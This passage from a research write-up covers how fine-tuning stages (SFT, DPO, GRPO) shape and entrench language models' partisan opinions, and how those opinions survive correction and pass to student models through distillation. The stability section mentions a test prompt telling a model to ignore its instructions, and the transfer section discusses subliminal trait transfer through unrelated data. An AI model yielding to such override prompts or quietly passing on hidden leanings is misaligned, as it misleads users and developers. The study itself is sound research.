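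The models' confidence provides better evidence. Liu and colleagues measure it on a scale from 0, for equal probabilities on all options, to 1, for certainty. With evenly mixed training data, confidence was below 0.25 after SFT alone, about 0.7 after SFT then DPO, and above 0.9 after SFT, then DPO, then GRPO. An even split between two answers scores 0 on a two-option question and 0.5 on a four-option one. SFT therefore seems to leave both answers likely, while adding DPO makes the model strongly favor one even when the data are balanced.

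This fits the theory of preference optimization. The DPO runs used β = 0.1. At that setting, a model that starts from an even split and reaches the optimum turns a 60% majority in the data into a 98% majority in its answers. The SFT optimum reproduces the shares in the data. If an assistant samples its answers, users would probably still hear both sides from the SFT model but mostly one side from the DPO model.

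GRPO's results are harder to explain this way. These runs had no KL penalty, so always giving the more common answer earns the highest average reward, yet the two sequences that end in GRPO showed the least amplification. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because GRPO's training signal is weak when the sampled answers agree, which may happen more often after DPO. If so, a low amplification score may reflect weak learning in the last stage rather than accurate copying of the data.

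### Uncovered questions

Training also changed the answers to questions that the data did not cover. A larger share of Democratic examples made these answers more Democratic, but mainly between *p* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.7. Outside that range the agreement score levelled off, so a dataset with only Democratic answers had little more effect than one with 70%. Averaged over all sequences and mixtures, Llama's agreement score on party questions differed from 0.5 by 0.36 on covered questions and 0.19 on uncovered ones.

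Liu and colleagues do not explain the levelling-off. It may occur because the model has to predict how a group would answer a new question. If it gives the answer it predicts most Democrats would choose, but that prediction is correct on only 75% of the questions, its agreement score stops near 0.75, however one-sided the data are.

The shift on questions the training data did not cover is what we would expect if training selects a character with a set of opinions. But scores on BBQ and another test of stereotypes changed little with the mixture of opinions. Scores on a third test, which measures discrimination in decisions about individuals, varied with the mixture, but in no consistent direction. If training selects a partisan character, that character's attitudes do not clearly extend to what these tests measure.

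Another possible explanation, and a simpler one, is that the models learned which number to give for each question rather than an opinion. They answer with a number, and the options always appeared in the same order during training. When the researchers reversed that order in the test, the effect of the mixture mostly reversed too. A model that had learned "2" for a question often kept answering "2" when that number stood for the opposite position. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect, more so after DPO or GRPO than after SFT alone.

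The researchers ran the reversal test on covered questions, where a model can memorize a number for each question. On uncovered questions, the model might instead rely on a learned general preference for high or low numbers. In the religion data, the evangelical answer has the higher number on 67% of the covered questions. If the uncovered questions are similar, a model that always picked the higher number would agree with evangelicals about two thirds of the time, and its agreement score would level off at that rate.

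Three ordinary instruction-tuned models also showed order effects. Reversing the options changed their answers more than changing the wording or the labels did. Weeber and colleagues reduced these effects by including both orders of the options in their training data.

### Reasoning before answering

In a second version of the experiment, the models wrote out their reasons before choosing an option. GPT-5.4 wrote the reasoning for the SFT and DPO examples and was told which answer to argue for. During GRPO, the models wrote their own reasoning.

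With reasoning, the agreement score on covered questions stayed close to *p*, so the models roughly reproduced the balance of the data. More Democratic examples still produced more Democratic answers. On uncovered questions, the effect of the mixture became even weaker.

After reasoning, the models took different sides on different questions, but their confidence was close to 1 for every mixture. The variety of the arguments in the training examples may partly explain why they took different sides, though the experiment did not test this. Without reasoning, 15 examples of "more" and 10 of "fewer" make "more" the most likely answer. With reasoning, those 25 examples begin in many different ways, and the most likely opening may be from an argument for "fewer". The model then continues that argument and answers "fewer".

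### Removing a learned preference

If demonstrations determine a model's opinions, later training should have difficulty changing what SFT taught. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained 11 copies of Llama with SFT on different mixtures of the party data. The copies' agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. The researchers then trained each copy further, varying the data in the last stage to see which mixture would bring its score back to 0.5.

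A second round of SFT on a mixture between 40% and 60% Democratic removed every preference, including the most extreme. DPO on evenly mixed data changed the models' preferences only slightly. The copy first trained only on Republican answers still favoured Republicans after DPO on 60% Democratic answers, became neutral at 70% and favoured Democrats at 80%.

The formula for preference optimization predicts a threshold of this kind. Suppose the odds against the Democratic answer are 1,000 to 1 after SFT. At β = 0.1, a 60% Democratic dataset multiplies the odds in favour of that answer by about 58, which is too little to make it the more likely one. A 70% dataset multiplies them by about 4,800, which is enough.

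GRPO did not change this copy's answers even when it rewarded only Democratic ones, probably because the model never wrote a Democratic answer in its eight samples, so there was nothing to reward. The copy trained only on Democratic answers became neutral when GRPO rewarded mostly Republican ones, so it must still have given some Republican answers.

Balance was hardest to restore after sequences that used both DPO and GRPO. The table shows how many of the 11 copies could not return to equal agreement, whatever mixture the last stage used.

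| Sequence | Llama | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 3 | 7 | 0 |

With a single stage of DPO or GRPO after SFT, at most two copies of each model failed. But in the longer sequences, the two stages before the last both used the original one-sided mixture. The preference may have lasted because the model had more training on that mixture, rather than because the methods were combined.

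As in *Value Drifts*, the learning rate differed between methods. It was 0.0002 for SFT and 0.000005 for DPO and GRPO, so SFT may have removed old preferences partly because it took larger steps.

The effect of the starting model also depended on the training method. Liu and colleagues repeated the party experiment with instruction-tuned versions of the three models. After SFT, the average agreement scores differed from those of the original base models by a mean of only 0.02. They differed more after DPO and GRPO, especially when most examples were Republican. SFT on new demonstrations for the same questions largely replaced the effects of the earlier instruction tuning, whereas DPO and GRPO preserved more of them. The experiment cannot show how much pretraining contributes, because the base models had no measurable opinions on this test.

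### Stability under pressure

Two models with the same agreement score can differ in how easily someone can change their answers. Liu and colleagues tested this on 297 trained copies of Llama. They measured the flip rate, which is the share of a model's answers for its preferred group that switch to the other group's majority answer.

The table shows four of the tests run on two-stage models that ended up favouring Democrats. One adds a claim that most people or researchers give the opposing answer, and another tells the model to ignore its instructions and give that answer. The other two change the model itself, one by undoing half of the last training stage and the other by training it on 40 opposing examples.

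| Preference after the first stage | Models | Claimed support | Direct order | Half of last stage undone | 40 opposing examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 15 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Democratic | 20 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Republican | 8 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Prompts most easily changed the answers of models that were neutral after the first stage. They hardly affected models that had switched from Republican to Democratic, but 59% of those models' Democratic answers flipped when the researchers undid half of the last stage. The early demonstrations had left a preference that the final agreement score did not show. The test itself explains some of this effect, since undoing part of a reversal should bring back part of the old preference.

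It is less obvious why a preference for Republicans would make later Democratic answers harder to change with a prompt. One-sided SFT gives every question a single answer, and the models become almost certain of it. They may have learned to ignore the rest of the prompt, which would make prompts less effective in either direction. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports a related effect, that one-sided post-training makes a model harder to steer toward other perspectives.

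### Transfer through ordinary tasks

Developers often train a small model on a larger model's answers, a method called distillation. To test whether distillation passes on opinions, Liu and colleagues used pairs of trained Llama models that favoured opposite groups as teachers. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from WinoGrande (identifying what a missing word refers to), MMLU (general knowledge) or GSM8K (school mathematics). The researchers then trained three smaller student models on these answers, with no opinion questions in the data.

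They then took the agreement score of the student whose teacher favoured group 1 and subtracted the score of the student whose teacher favoured group 2. The table gives the average gap, and the gap between the teachers for comparison.

| Model | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.628 | 0.292 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.015 | 0.010 |
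| OLMo 2 1B | 0.056 | 0.038 |

The students' average gaps are positive but small, between 2% and 9% of the teachers' gap on covered questions. A single gap of this size could be noise, because agreement scores in the main experiment typically varied by 0.01 to 0.08 between random seeds. The averages are stronger evidence because each covers 45 pairs of students, though Qwen's leave some doubt.

Some of the transfer may come from students copying how often their teacher chose each option number. On WinoGrande, two opposed teachers differed by up to 65 percentage points in how often they answered "1". But the transfer also occurred with MMLU's lettered options and with written solutions to GSM8K problems.

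Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through unrelated data. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) studied it with teachers that favoured a certain animal and wrote only sequences of numbers. When a Pythia teacher and student started from the same model, 97% of students came to favour the animal more than any control did, and the median rise in probability among those students was 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo models, only 14% did, with a median rise of 2.5 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen for three animals. Small gaps between different models, like those in the experiment on opinions, are therefore plausible but may not recur.

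If the effect is real, demonstrations written by another assistant can pass on a slight lean even when they contain only mathematics. Training directly on opinions had a far larger effect.

### What the design leaves out

The models could answer only by choosing an option, so the experiment cannot show whether they would argue for the same side in free text. It also cannot measure a change toward balanced answers or refusals. The agreement score excludes answers that match neither group's majority, which made up 8% to 19% of answers on uncovered questions but usually less than 3% on covered ones.

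The training examples stated opinions outright and covered the same questions as half of the test. With an ordinary dataset, a model might pick up a preference on immigration from a few conversations, or from the style of answers on other topics. Even in the most diluted version of the experiment, opinion questions made up one sixth of the data. The main models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may respond differently.

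SFT always came before DPO, so the experiment cannot show how training on comparisons would affect a model that had not been trained on demonstrations. Every DPO stage also started from a model that had learned to choose between these options by number.

A follow-up could shuffle the options during training and have the models write short essays on questions the training data didn't cover. If models trained on Democratic and Republican answers still took different sides, a habit of choosing certain option numbers could not explain the difference.
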